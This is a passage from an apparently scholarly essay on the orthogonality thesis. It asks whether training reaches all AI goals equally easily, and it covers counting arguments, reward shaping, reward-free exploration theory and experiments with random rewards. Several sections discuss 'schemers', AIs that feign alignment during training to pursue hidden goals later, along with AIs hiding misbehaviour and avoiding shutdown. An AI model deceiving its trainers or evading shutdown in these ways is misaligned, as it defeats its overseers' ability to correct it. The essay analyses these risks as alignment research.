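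- **Pragmatic inevitability:** there is some goal G such that almost all of these methods produce an agent that behaves as if it were pursuing G, perhaps among other goals.

Implementation dependence is much weaker than the some-procedure claim because it requires only that two broad kinds of goal be reachable. Value loadability is close to the one-procedure claim. Yudkowsky opposes pragmatic inevitability, which he thinks underlies most stories in which future AIs all simply "want" something, such as their own survival. None of the three addresses how difficult it is to reach a goal.

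Yudkowsky calls implementation dependence the core of the argument that solving the alignment problem is both necessary and possible. He also says that it rules out scenarios based on pragmatic inevitability, but both can be true. Suppose 99 out of 100 feasible methods produced an AI that seized power for its own sake, while the other produced one that shared our values. Implementation dependence would be true because we could build either kind of AI, but pragmatic inevitability would also be true.

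Yudkowsky has since rejected reading the orthogonality thesis as a claim that training reaches all goals equally easily. *Orthogonality*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies his book with Nate Soares, explains that the thesis implies nothing about how easy it is to create an AI with a particular goal, and that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others.

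### What an argument for AI risk has to assume

Bostrom set out to attack the view that a sufficiently intelligent AI *must* be good, and the possibility reading is enough to refute it. If even one highly intelligent agent with terrible goals could exist, the view is false, however hard that agent would be to train.

The thesis is less useful against someone who says that every AI people could build will be good if it is read only as a claim about what is possible. If the only possible paperclip maximisers were planners too large to fit in the universe, nobody could build one by mistake. Yudkowsky wants the thesis to support the claim that developers could "screw up" and get an AI that doesn't decide to be nice. For that he needs implementation dependence, or something like it, as well as the possibility of such an AI.

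Neither claim implies that a bad outcome is likely. The forum post *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, in which one of the two philosophers presents Müller and Cannon's paper, reconstructs the standard argument and concludes only that a superintelligence *might* have a goal at odds with human existence. One critic made the same point with an analogy borrowed from Garfinkel, arguing that cars could in principle be given any goals, but that we can infer almost nothing from this about what the cars on our roads will do.

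Anyone who says that misalignment is likely therefore needs a claim about what training tends to produce. Yudkowsky and Soares make one. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to their book, takes their central thesis to be that AIs trained by methods resembling today's will have preferences very different from ours, and will kill everyone once they become powerful enough. The reply objects that they support this with an analogy to evolution and not with evidence that could prove them wrong. Whether or not this objection is fair, the dispute is about what training produces, so arguments about which agents are possible cannot settle it.

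Something similar may be true of the instrumental convergence thesis, the other premise that usually accompanies orthogonality. According to this thesis, agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for expecting AIs to disempower humanity requires a strong version of the thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes a version that strong.

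Whether the claim that training reaches all goals equally easily supports pessimism depends on how much control developers have over which goal a system ends up with, which the accessibility reading doesn't specify. If developers can choose the goal, the claim is reassuring, since a friendly goal would be no harder to reach than any other. But it is worrying if training settles on a goal more or less by chance, because friendly goals are probably rare among possible goals.

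### The charge of equivocation

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses people who worry about AI of switching between claims of different strengths. When challenged, they defend only the claim that intelligent AI with unfriendly goals is theoretically possible. At other times they talk as if they had shown that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, or even that intelligence and goals are almost entirely independent (the independence claim). If the independence claim were true, and goals were spread across an enormous space where only a tiny part is compatible with human survival, misaligned AI would be nearly certain.

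According to the post, the wording of the original papers is partly to blame. Armstrong writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. The post interprets this to mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but says a reader could easily conclude that all combinations are about equally likely. The word "orthogonal" is also misleading, because many people who know it from statistics take it to mean "uncorrelated". Yet Bostrom's remark about paperclip makers implies that there is some relationship between intelligence and goals.

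The post's two small polls are weak evidence that people misread the thesis. Someone pointed out that respondents who chose "no relationship" may have meant only that neither thing logically implies the other. The post nevertheless includes a guess that between 20% and 80% of people in the effective altruism movement who know the thesis believe the independence version. It also cites a paper on food supplies after global catastrophes, which cites Bostrom for the statement that an artificial intelligence's goals are "essentially arbitrary". This is better evidence than the polls because it shows a cautious claim about possibility becoming a stronger claim when another author cites it.

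Defenders reply that the thesis was never meant to show that misalignment is likely. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, it is meant to answer the intuition that a superintelligence would find it stupid to pursue something boring or pointless. One commenter on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objected that Yudkowsky's argument from orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the possibility of rapid capability gains shows only that AI won't *necessarily* be aligned, not that aligning it will be hard. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky immediately gives further reasons why the problem might be difficult. On this evidence, Yudkowsky isn't equivocating, although people who repeat only the first part of his argument may be.

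Other defenders accept that there is a gap but think it is easy to fill. They say that orthogonality is essential to the classic arguments, but that those arguments need other premises too. The premise people most often add is that an AI picked at random would probably not be aligned. Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, gave a short form of this counting argument when he asked why we should expect to hit such a small target in such an enormous space without a specific reason to think so.

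### The counting argument

According to the counting argument, a superintelligent AI could end up with any of a vast number of goals, very few of which are compatible with human survival. Unless there is a good reason to think training strongly favours those few, the AI will probably end up with one of the others.

Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, discussed a version of this argument about "schemers", AIs that pretend to share their developers' goals during training so that they can pursue their own later. According to this version, an AI that sincerely wants to do what its developers reward needs a fairly specific goal, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well during training would help it achieve that goal. There are therefore "more" possible schemers than sincere AIs that get a high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect training to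 produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything useful. Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which gives roughly 10 to the power 430 million ways to assign a sum to every pair. If the network is trained on 992 of the problems, nearly all the assignments that get those 992 right give nonsense for the rest. The proportion that get even half of the new problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. Counting these assignments would lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, but such networks do learn to add.

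Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can reach bad solutions, which fit the training data but fail on new data. Goldstein's group trained networks in the usual way but added a reward for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and did no better than chance on new data. Many of them had weights close to those of good networks. In one illustration, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new data while passing close to solutions that scored below 53%, where guessing would score 50%.

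This example shows the difference between what is possible and what training reaches. The bad networks vastly outnumber the good ones and people can make them on purpose, but ordinary training does not produce them.

Belrose and Pope blame the failure on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give all possible outcomes the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. They point out that the results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Anyone who wants to measure ease of training has the same problem of deciding how to spread probability over goals. Belrose and Pope also doubt that training tends to produce an AI with a "goal slot" that could hold anything. Citing Millidge's point that keeping goals separate takes extra resources, they suggest that an AI learns a collection of habits suited to different contexts, some of which people then describe as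 goals. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he finds a "hazy" version of the counting argument more convincing. This version is only that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think training would avoid it. They answer that there also seem to be lots of ways for a network to memorise its training data and learn nothing general.

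### Can the counting argument be repaired?

Some defenders say that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Steven Byrnes argued in the comments on their post that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. Suppose that 30 bits specify a network. If a simple rule needs only 10 of those bits, the other 20 can take any values, so about a million networks (2²⁰) follow it. A rule that needs 20 bits leaves only 10 free, so only 1,024 networks (2¹⁰) follow it. If we count networks instead of rules, the simple rule is about a thousand times more likely. Since addition is much simpler than a random table of 100 million answers, this way of counting predicts that the network will learn to add.

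Byrnes thinks the repaired argument is still cause for alarm. An AI might have any of a very large number of goals, and helpfulness is only one of them. A very simple specification might even leave the goal to chance, as if a program contained the words "the goal is" followed by whatever happened to be in the computer's memory. Any such goal could fit the training data, because a sufficiently capable AI would give the right answers to avoid being found out. He concedes that deception takes more computation than honesty, which counts somewhat against schemers. He also limits the argument to AIs that are already capable of effective deception and long-term planning.

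The reader who had objected to the original argument asked what counting still adds if simplicity determines the answer. Almost all lottery tickets lose, and each has the same chance, so you can reasonably conclude that yours will lose. But suppose a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be very confident that the chance of heads is close to 0.6. Another commenter replied that we can multiply the number of possibilities by their probabilities. He claimed that most goals turn out to be misaligned under every reasonable way of doing this.

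The dispute is clearer with some algebra. Let f be the fraction of goals that are friendly, and suppose that training makes each friendly goal b times as likely as each unfriendly one. The chance of a friendly AI is then:

bf / (bf + 1 − f)

If one goal in a million is friendly and training has no bias, b is 1 and the chance of getting a friendly goal is one in a million. If b is a million, the chance is about 50%, and if b is a billion, it is 99.9%. So the counting argument can fail even if friendly goals are extremely rare, but only if training favours them very strongly. The addition example shows that biases far larger than this occur, but not that training has such a bias towards friendliness.

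*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes a similar point with a biological example from the post's comments. Perhaps only a minuscule fraction of the possible DNA sequences for animals at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce an animal with legs. This doesn't mean that intelligent animals almost never have legs, because evolution does not pick DNA sequences at random. According to the post, we don't know how hard it would be to design a training process that selects for AIs that don't kill us as reliably as evolution selects for legs. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the post accepts that counting provides some evidence, but holds that this evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how developers actually train their systems.

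One defender of the counting argument in that discussion still thought the count was informative, but largely agreed that almost all the work is in figuring out how the details of training change the odds that a superintelligent network is friendly. For illustration, he made up odds of about one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ for a randomly chosen network, then guessed that training on human data followed by further training might raise the chance to around 50%. To get from such extreme odds to about 50%, he has to rely almost entirely on his beliefs about training.

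Another reply appeals to history. Machine learning researchers worried about networks memorising their data and spent years developing techniques to prevent it. Before that work, people who predicted that naive training would go wrong would often have been right. Developers may now be in the same position with scheming, except that they might not get many chances to learn from failure. This is a fair warning against complacency, but it doesn't justify inferring that bad outcomes are likely from how many of them are possible.

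### Which goals might be easier?

If training reaches some goals more easily than others, AI could be more or less dangerous as a result. Christiano commented on Yudkowsky's page that most plausible ways for orthogonality to fail would be "bad news, perhaps very bad news". Yudkowsky describes a variant of Christiano's worry about sensory input, which Christiano takes seriously but doesn't consider the most likely possibility. In this variant, only goals about sensory data might remain stable in a powerful AI, because only these can be adequately supervised when the AI retrains its own parts. Developers would then be unable to reach human-friendly goals.

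Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the bias to be unfavourable, but for nearly opposite reasons. Bostrom thinks the easy goals are the simple ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps to improve its score, makes it disproportionately easy to instil "complex, weird, and unintended" preferences, as they put it on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They may disagree partly because Bostrom was writing in 2012 about goals that programmers might specify, while Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about goals that emerge from training.

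*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* lists several ways in which the bias might be favourable. The most practical route to advanced AI might be to copy human brains or simulate evolution, either of which could produce motives like those of existing animals. It might also be impossible, or much harder, to model social behaviour well without acquiring some genuine sense of social responsibility. A commenter on a related post suggested that if AI develops slowly and developers delete systems that misbehave, there will be something like evolutionary pressure towards friendliness. That pressure would not eliminate AIs that hide their misbehaviour.

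Heylighen's argument about human writing is another reason for optimism. So is Belrose and Pope's observation that networks usually generalise the way their developers want, since otherwise nobody would pay for them. But a network can generalise well on the tasks its developers check and still behave badly in situations they didn't think to test. All of these are conjectures about the size and direction of a bias, and researchers can investigate them only by training systems and looking at what they learn.

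## How can "equally easy to train" be measured?

To compare how easily training reaches two goals, we need a unit of training effort and a standard of success that works for both. Let C_T(g, c) be the average number of episodes a training procedure T needs to reach competence c on goal g, or infinity if T never reaches it.

Raw scores can't serve as competence because reward functions use different scales. A perfect chess program might average +1 per game, while a perfect walking robot might collect thousands of points. The following formula puts them on one scale:

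competence = (score − random score) / (best known score − random score)

Competence is scored so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best known behaviour gets 1. Suppose an agent loses one point for each step it takes to leave a maze. If a random walker takes 200 steps, the best known route takes 20, and a trained agent takes 50, the trained agent's competence is (−50 + 200) / (−20 + 200), or about 0.83.

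The formula depends on how hard people have looked for good behaviour. If the best known score is a tenth of what is achievable, an agent that matches it counts as fully competent, so neglected goals look easier than they are. If nobody has ever beaten random behaviour, competence is undefined. The average in C_T becomes infinite if even one run in a hundred never reaches c. An experimenter with a limited budget would do better to report the median, or the share of runs that reached c.

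### Three claims of equality

With this notation, "equally easy" could mean any of three things:

- **Exact equality:** C_T(g, c) is the same for every goal g.
- **Equality within a factor k:** for any two goals, the larger cost is at most k times the smaller.
- **Equality after allowing for task difficulty:** the ratio C_T(g, c) / D(g, c) is the same for every goal, to within a factor k. Here D(g, c) stands for how hard it is to work out what would achieve g, whoever wants it achieved.

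Exact equality is too strict to be interesting, since a difference of one training episode refutes it. Equality within a factor of k is a looser claim, and its strength depends on the k chosen in advance. The claim is bold when k is 2 but weakens as k grows, until it is almost empty at a billion.

The version that allows for task difficulty is the training counterpart of Yudkowsky's strong form. It needs a way to measure D. The minimum training required across all possible procedures can't serve as D, because for any achievable goal some procedure starts with weights that already contain a competent policy and so requires no training. D therefore has to come from a restricted set of procedures, such as those fixed before anyone picks the goal, or from a feature of the task itself, such as the number of correct decisions it takes. Whether this version holds may depend on the choice of measure.

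### A lock with ten steps

One example is a lock that opens after ten correct actions in a row. Each step has two possible actions, and the wrong one ends the episode. Reward A is 1 when the lock opens. Reward B is 1 after the first correct action.

A simple learner acts at random until it receives a reward and then repeats what worked. It has a 1 in 2 chance of earning reward B in any episode, so it waits 2 episodes on average. To earn reward A, it has to guess ten actions correctly. It has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so in any episode, so it waits 1,024 episodes on average.

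Another learner remembers its failures. Each failed episode reveals one wrong action, and since there are only two options, the other must be right. It can fail at most ten times before it opens the lock, so it earns reward A by the 11th episode and reward B by the 2nd. A planner that knows the rules of the lock can work out the right actions in advance and earn either reward in its first episode.

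| Procedure | Average episodes for reward A | Average episodes for reward B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random trial | 1,024 | 2 | 512 |
| Remembering failures | 6 (at most 11) | 1.5 (at most 2) | 4 |
| Planning with known rules | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Exact equality holds only for the planner, and only if we measure experience rather than computation, because planning ten actions takes more computation than planning one. Equality within a factor of 10 holds for the planner and for the learner that remembers. For random trial, no fixed factor k is large enough if the lock can be any length. On a 20-step lock, random trial needs about a million episodes for reward A, while the learner that remembers needs 11 on average.

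To allow for task difficulty, we can divide the number of episodes by D, the number of correct actions a reward requires, which is 10 for A and 1 for B. The learner that remembers then needs 0.6 episodes per correct action for A and 1.5 for B, and these figures stay within a factor of 3 of each other however long the lock is. Random trial needs about 102 for A and 2 for B, and this gap grows without limit as the lock gets longer.

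So it makes no sense to call reward A hard to train without naming a procedure. Changing the procedure can even change which of two rewards is harder. For example, reward B and its opposite, which is given for a *wrong* first action, are equally easy under random trial. But a network whose starting weights make it choose the correct first action 99% of the time would take about 1 episode to receive reward B and about 100 to receive its opposite. If the starting weights instead made it choose a wrong first action 99% of the time, these numbers would swap.

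The accessibility reading refers to "training procedures" in general. If it means that goals are equally easy to train under every procedure, random trial on the lock is a counterexample for any k below 512. If it means only that they are equally easy under some procedure, the planner is an example, at least for these two rewards. The version worth testing is about the procedures people actually use.

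### One goal, many reward functions

C_T(g, c) measures how hard a goal is to train, but a programmer can only train an agent on a reward function, and many reward functions express the same goal. For example, multiplying every reward by 7 doesn't change the best policy.

A less obvious change is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) as a safe way to give a learner additional guidance. The programmer picks a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to each state. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor.

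*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short derivation of why this is harmless. Over an episode of T steps, the extra rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because the terms in the middle cancel. The policy doesn't affect the starting state s₀, and the γᵀΦ(s_T) term disappears if the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, or if the task goes on forever with a bounded potential and γ below 1. In either case, every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. Ng and his colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward for moving between states might change which policy is best.

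Shaping can still greatly change how much training is needed. Suppose a learner uses a simple version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm. It keeps a table of estimates, one for each action at each step of the lock, all starting at 0. It always takes the action with the higher estimate and chooses at random if they are equal. After each action, it replaces that action's estimate with the reward it received plus the higher of the two estimates for the next step. With reward A, every failure leaves the whole table at 0, so the learner acts at random until it first opens the lock, which takes 1,024 episodes on average.

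We can now add a potential that is 1 at the start, rises by 1 with each correct action and falls to 0 when the episode ends. The first nine correct actions each add 1 to the total reward, and the action that ends the episode subtracts all the accumulated potential. A failed episode now totals −1 instead of 0, and a successful one totals 0 instead of 1, so opening the lock is still exactly 1 point better than failing. But the learner now gives each wrong action a negative estimate and won't repeat it, so it opens the lock within 11 episodes. The goal and the algorithm are the same, and the average number of episodes needed has fallen by a factor of more than 90.

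Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a table-based learner with shaping behaves like one without shaping that has the potential added to its initial estimates. This holds whenever the learner chooses actions by the differences between its estimates, as most do. For such learners, shaping that makes a reward harder to learn from is equivalent to a worse set of initial estimates. The proof covers tables, so it doesn't directly apply to neural networks.

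A given behaviour has the same competence under either reward. Multiplying the rewards by 7 multiplies the numerator and denominator of the competence formula by 7, and the constant added by shaping drops out when we subtract the random score. This is an advantage, but it means that C_T(g, c) has no single value until someone specifies which reward function represents the goal. That might be the one that trains fastest, or the one a programmer would naturally write. If an experimenter trains one agent on each of two goals and finds a thousandfold difference in C_T, the reason may be only that one of the rewards was badly written.

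Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) study this choice directly in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*. They measure progress by how often the learner prefers the action the designer wants, rather than by reward, because a reward function that gives out more reward isn't necessarily better at teaching the behaviour. They also describe a 1993 result about tasks where an agent has to reach a goal state. If the agent receives +1 at the goal and nothing on the way, Q-learning that starts with a table of zeros can take a time that grows exponentially with the number of states. If the agent instead loses a point for every step, the time grows only with the square of the number of states, because the agent learns to avoid actions it has already tried.

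This advice doesn't work for the lock, where a wrong action ends the episode. An agent that lost a point per step would do best by failing immediately, so the penalty would change the goal.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) sorts reward functions into groups that lead to the same result, such as the same set of best policies. Within a particular environment, these groups include more than the reward functions that differ only by shaping and scaling. For example, changing the reward for an event that can't happen there makes no difference. One robot might receive 1 point per can, and another might receive 1 point per can and 1,000 per paperclip. If both train in a room without paperclips, their training is identical. C_T therefore measures how hard it is to become competent in the training environment,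 and two very different final goals can have the same C_T.

### What counts as an arbitrary goal?

Anyone who claims that training works for an arbitrary goal, or for nearly every goal, has to say how they would sample the goals. There is no default method, because rewards can be any real numbers and nobody can sample uniformly from an unlimited range.

The lock shows how much the choice matters. Suppose it gives a single reward after the nth correct action, with n equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. Random trial takes 2ⁿ episodes on average to reach the reward. Half of these goals take 32 episodes or fewer on average, but the mean over all ten is about 205 because the last few take so many more. If the reward always comes after the tenth correct action, every goal takes 1,024 episodes on average.

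Now suppose that each of the ten correct actions has its own reward, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and that wrong actions earn nothing. Most of these goals give the learner some guidance from its first correct action. In about 18% of draws, however, the running total of rewards never rises above zero, so the best policy is to choose the wrong action immediately. An experimenter who drew rewards this way would find many goals easy to learn partly because they required the learner to do little.

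Drawing reward functions evenly is also different from drawing goals evenly. Sowerby and colleagues gave each square of a small grid a random reward between −1 and 1, and their target policy was the best one for about 5,000 of some ten million such reward functions, or about 0.05%. Other policies will be best more or less often, and one that makes no sense under almost any reward will hardly ever come up.

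In large environments, whether goals are equally easy to train may depend entirely on the distribution they are drawn from. If a programmer drew a separate random reward for every possible image from a robot's camera, learning the reward for one image would not help the robot predict the reward for another, and it would hardly ever see the same image twice. If the programmer instead drew short computer programs at random and used each as a reward function, most of the rewards would follow some simple rule that a network might learn. Almost all reward functions are patternless if we count each one equally, so "nearly every goal" could mean almost entirely noise. Experiments that measure differences between random rewards provide evidence only about the distribution they used.

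### Exploring once for every reward

One line of theory comes close to proving the accessibility reading for certain environments. It starts from the idea that once an agent has learned where each action leads, it can plan for any reward without further experience, like the planner that knew the rules of the lock.

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a procedure with a guarantee:

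1. For each state and each time step, the agent learns policies that reach that state at that time as often as possible. It does this with a temporary reward that pays only for being there.
2. It runs these policies many times, picking among them at random, and records what happens.
3. It uses the records to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each next state.
4. Someone then supplies a reward function, and the agent computes a good policy from its estimates without collecting any more data.

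Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. With probability at least 1 − p, the procedure finds policies whose return is within roughly ε of the best possible, for any number of reward functions, including ones that an adversary designs after the exploration is over. The number of episodes it needs is at most a constant times

H⁵S²Aι/ε² + H⁷S⁴Aι³/ε, where ι = log(SAH/(pε)).

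Later work has reduced the dependence on H. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves that every method with such a guarantee needs at least on the order of H³S²A/ε² episodes. An earlier algorithm already achieves this bound, apart from logarithmic factors. Learning a single known reward takes on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes, so in the worst case, preparing for every possible reward takes about S times as many episodes as learning one.

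An agent needs less training when the possible rewards are a fixed list that it knows in advance. According to *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), such an agent can learn good policies for all M reward functions on the list with about log M times the training needed for one. For a thousand rewards, that is a factor of about 7, using natural logarithms and ignoring the smaller terms, whereas training for each reward separately would take a thousand times as much. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) explains that an agent exploring for one task may neglect parts of the environment that matter for another.

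These results are good evidence that one procedure can work for all goals with similar amounts of data, but they rest on strong assumptions. The states and actions must be few enough to list, and the agent must be able to tell the states apart. Episodes have a fixed length, and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, the planner also receives the reward function. Zhang and colleagues show that if the agent has to estimate rewards from samples, the data it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of tasks, so no finite amount of exploration is enough for an unlimited number of tasks.

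The guarantee also gives only an upper bound on the number of episodes needed. The lock has 12 states if we include "open" and "failed", so with ε at 0.1 the expression H³S²A/ε² comes to about 29 million episodes. The learner that recorded its failures needed at most 11. The bound is the same for all rewards, but a procedure that directs its exploration toward a particular reward may need far fewer episodes for some rewards than for others.

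Another problem is that ε is an absolute amount of reward, while competence is relative to what is achievable. If the best policy beats random behaviour by 1 point, an agent within 0.1 of the best has a competence of at least 0.9. But suppose the goal is to reach a state that even the best policy reaches only once in a thousand episodes. The best policy then beats random behaviour by at most 0.001 points, so a competence of 0.9 requires an ε of 0.0001 or less, which makes the leading term of the bound at least a million times larger than it was with an ε of 0.1. Jin and colleagues deliberately ignore states that no policy is likely to reach, because they contribute so little to the return. This is sensible if the aim is to collect reward, but someone's final goal might concern such a state. Even in a small environment, the theory supports the claim that goals are about equally easy to train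 only for goals where the best policy beats random behaviour by similar amounts.

Without extra structure, the bound is useless for large environments. It grows with the square of the number of states, and a 64-by-64-pixel camera image with 256 shades of grey has about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible values. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a list of d known features describes each state and action, and that both the rewards and the probabilities of the next state are linear functions of these features. Exploration then takes on the order of d³H⁶/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms, however many states there are. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that in this setting, exploring for all such rewards takes no more episodes than learning one, apart from powers of H.

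The assumption is restrictive because it excludes every reward that isn't a linear function of the features, which is nearly all rewards when there are a hundred features and a billion states. A weaker assumption may not be enough for efficient reward-free exploration. Wang and colleagues consider environments where only the long-term value of each action under the best policy is linear in the features. Reward-free exploration can then require a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H, even if nothing in the environment is random. In such deterministic environments, an agent that knows its reward from the start needs only a polynomial number of episodes, so preparing for every goal can be exponentially harder than learning one.

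*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026), a survey, warns against applying the linear results to deep reinforcement learning by treating a network's learned features as the known ones, because this violates the results' assumptions and can produce misleading confidence. Deep reinforcement learning has also mostly used cruder exploration. Jin and colleagues observed in 2020 that essentially all the standard algorithms in practical use relied on simple randomisation or a variant of it, and random trial needed 1,024 episodes to open the lock.

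## What happened when reinforcement learning agents were trained on arbitrary rewards?

Researchers have trained agents on random or interchangeable rewards several times, though none of the studies below were designed to test the orthogonality thesis. One group wanted a baseline for a different method, and another wanted to advise programmers who write reward functions. Others hoped to predict how agents behave in unfamiliar places, or to build an agent that can take on a new task without further training. As a result, they often didn't measure what someone interested in the thesis would want to know.

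### Random rewards for simulated bodies

In *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018) studied how an agent could learn many distinct behaviours without being given a task. In their method, the agent receives a label at the start of each episode, and a second network, the decoder, predicts that label from the agent's movements. The agent earns more reward when the decoder assigns a higher probability to the correct label, so it learns to move in a recognisably different way for each one. For comparison, Achiam and colleagues also replaced the decoder with random reward functions.

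They used three simulated bodies: the Cheetah, which runs along a straight track, the Swimmer, a jointed chain in a fluid, and the four-legged Ant. The state s of each body is a list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. For each label c, they drew a list of random weights v_c, scaled so that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The reward at each step was

R = v_c · s,

which means multiplying each number in the state by its weight and adding up the results. They thought it plausible that rewards like this would produce the sort of movement people expect from such bodies.

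In one version of the experiment, a single agent learned 64 random rewards at once, with the same settings as in the main experiments. In the other, the agent had only one random reward to learn, in case 64 were too many to learn together.

In each run with the Cheetah, the 64 behaviours fell into roughly two groups, one running forwards at one speed and the other backwards at another. The Swimmer hardly moved. None of the Ant's behaviours was consistent from one episode to the next. Agents with a single random reward did no better. Achiam and colleagues concluded that these rewards don't lead to interesting behaviour on these bodies, though they allowed that random rewards of some other form might.

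Achiam and colleagues found these arbitrary rewards very hard to optimise, but their published scores don't show whether training failed. The scores are the Cheetah's final position, the distance of the Swimmer and the Ant from their starting points, and the number of times the Ant turned in a circle. None of these is the reward the agents were trained to increase, so an agent could do very well on its random reward and still score very poorly on these measures.

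Suppose a body's state consists only of its forward speed and the angle of one knee, which ranges from −1 to 1. The random reward weights are 0.6 for speed and 0.8 for the knee. If the body can run at a speed of 5 while its knee swings evenly back and forth, running earns 3 points per step on average. Standing still with the knee at 1 earns 0.8, so the best policy is to run forwards. If the weight on speed is −0.6, the best policy is to run backwards. A random weight on speed is positive about half the time, so a set of perfectly trained agents would split into forward and backward runners, much as the Cheetah's behaviours did. Now suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.8 again, but the body's top speed is only 0.5. Moving earns 0.3 per step on average and holding the knee at 1 still earns 0.8, so a perfectly trained agent would hardly move, much like the Swimmer.

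The real bodies have more joints than this, and we can't tell from the published scores whether these reasons explain the agents' behavior. But the Swimmer rarely travelled far with the decoder's reward either, so its stillness may have had little to do with random rewards. The Ant's inconsistency looks more like a failure of training, since a well-trained agent usually behaves much the same way each time. But a reward that depends mainly on the Ant's posture could also explain the inconsistency, because it would leave the Ant free to wander.

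Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that researchers who judge a reward function by the behaviour of an agent trained on it cannot tell whether bad behaviour comes from the reward or from the training algorithm. Wulfe and colleagues suggest comparing reward functions directly, without training an agent, but this would not show how well training works. To show that, Achiam and colleagues would have needed to report the agents' competence on the random rewards themselves.

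The main experiments by Achiam and colleagues suggest another reason not to expect much from a random reward. With the decoder, a simulated hand learned all 64 behaviours in fewer than 2,000 rounds of training. A humanoid body called "toddler", whose state is a list of 335 numbers, had learned only 40 behaviours after 15,000 rounds, and these were extremely unnatural. Achiam and colleagues explain that the movements people consider natural are a vanishingly small part of what a complicated body can do, so an agent has no reason to find them unless its reward favours them. On this view, one should expect dull or bizarre behaviour from an agent that has successfully optimised an arbitrary reward.

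### Thousands of rewards for one route

Sowerby and colleagues measured how fast agents learned in a small grid from a textbook, which contains a goal and lava. The agent moves in the direction it chooses 80% of the time and slips to one side the rest of the time. They ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps on each of the roughly 5,000 random reward functions that favoured their target policy. They counted the steps at which the learner preferred the correct action and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

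An agent that fully optimised any of the 5,000 reward functions would end up with the same policy, but agents learned it much faster with some than with others. Sowerby and colleagues trace much of the difference to how far ahead an agent has to look. For each reward function, they calculated the lowest discount factor at which that policy was still optimal, which they call the subjective discount.

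Suppose a reward of 1 lies ten steps to the right and a reward of 0.5 lies one step to the left, and reaching either ends the episode. Going right is worth γ¹⁰ and going left is worth 0.5γ, so going right is better only if γ is above about 0.93. If the reward on the left is only 0.1, going right is better for any γ above about 0.77. Going right is therefore the best policy under both reward functions when γ is 0.95, but with the smaller reward on the left it is best even for a fairly short-sighted agent. In the grid, agents usually learned faster from reward functions with a low threshold, or subjective discount.

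They then wrote a program that designs rewards with this in mind. The textbook's reward function gives a penalty of 0.04 per step, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for the lava. The program changed the step penalty to about 0.022 and the goal reward to about 0.61. Over 100,000 steps, the learner preferred the right action 88,364 times with the new rewards and 83,666 times with the old ones, so it was wrong about 29% less often.

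More frequent rewards did not always help. On a chain of 60 states, Sowerby and colleagues compared two reward functions that gave the learner some reward in every state. The program designed one, and the researchers chose the other so that the best action in each state was worth barely more than the next best. The learner did much worse with the second.

Like the shaped rewards for the lock, these rewards all favour a single behaviour. The results can't show whether some behaviours are harder to learn than others, because Sowerby and colleagues set aside the millions of reward functions that favoured a different policy and did not report how quickly an agent would learn from them. Their learner also stored its estimates in a table. A neural network generalises from one state to another, so the rewards it learns from fastest might be different.

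### Twelve goals in the same mazes

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained neural networks to reach different goals in otherwise identical environments. They studied goal misgeneralisation, where an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its programmer rewarded. They hoped to predict from an agent's training history which goal it would pursue.

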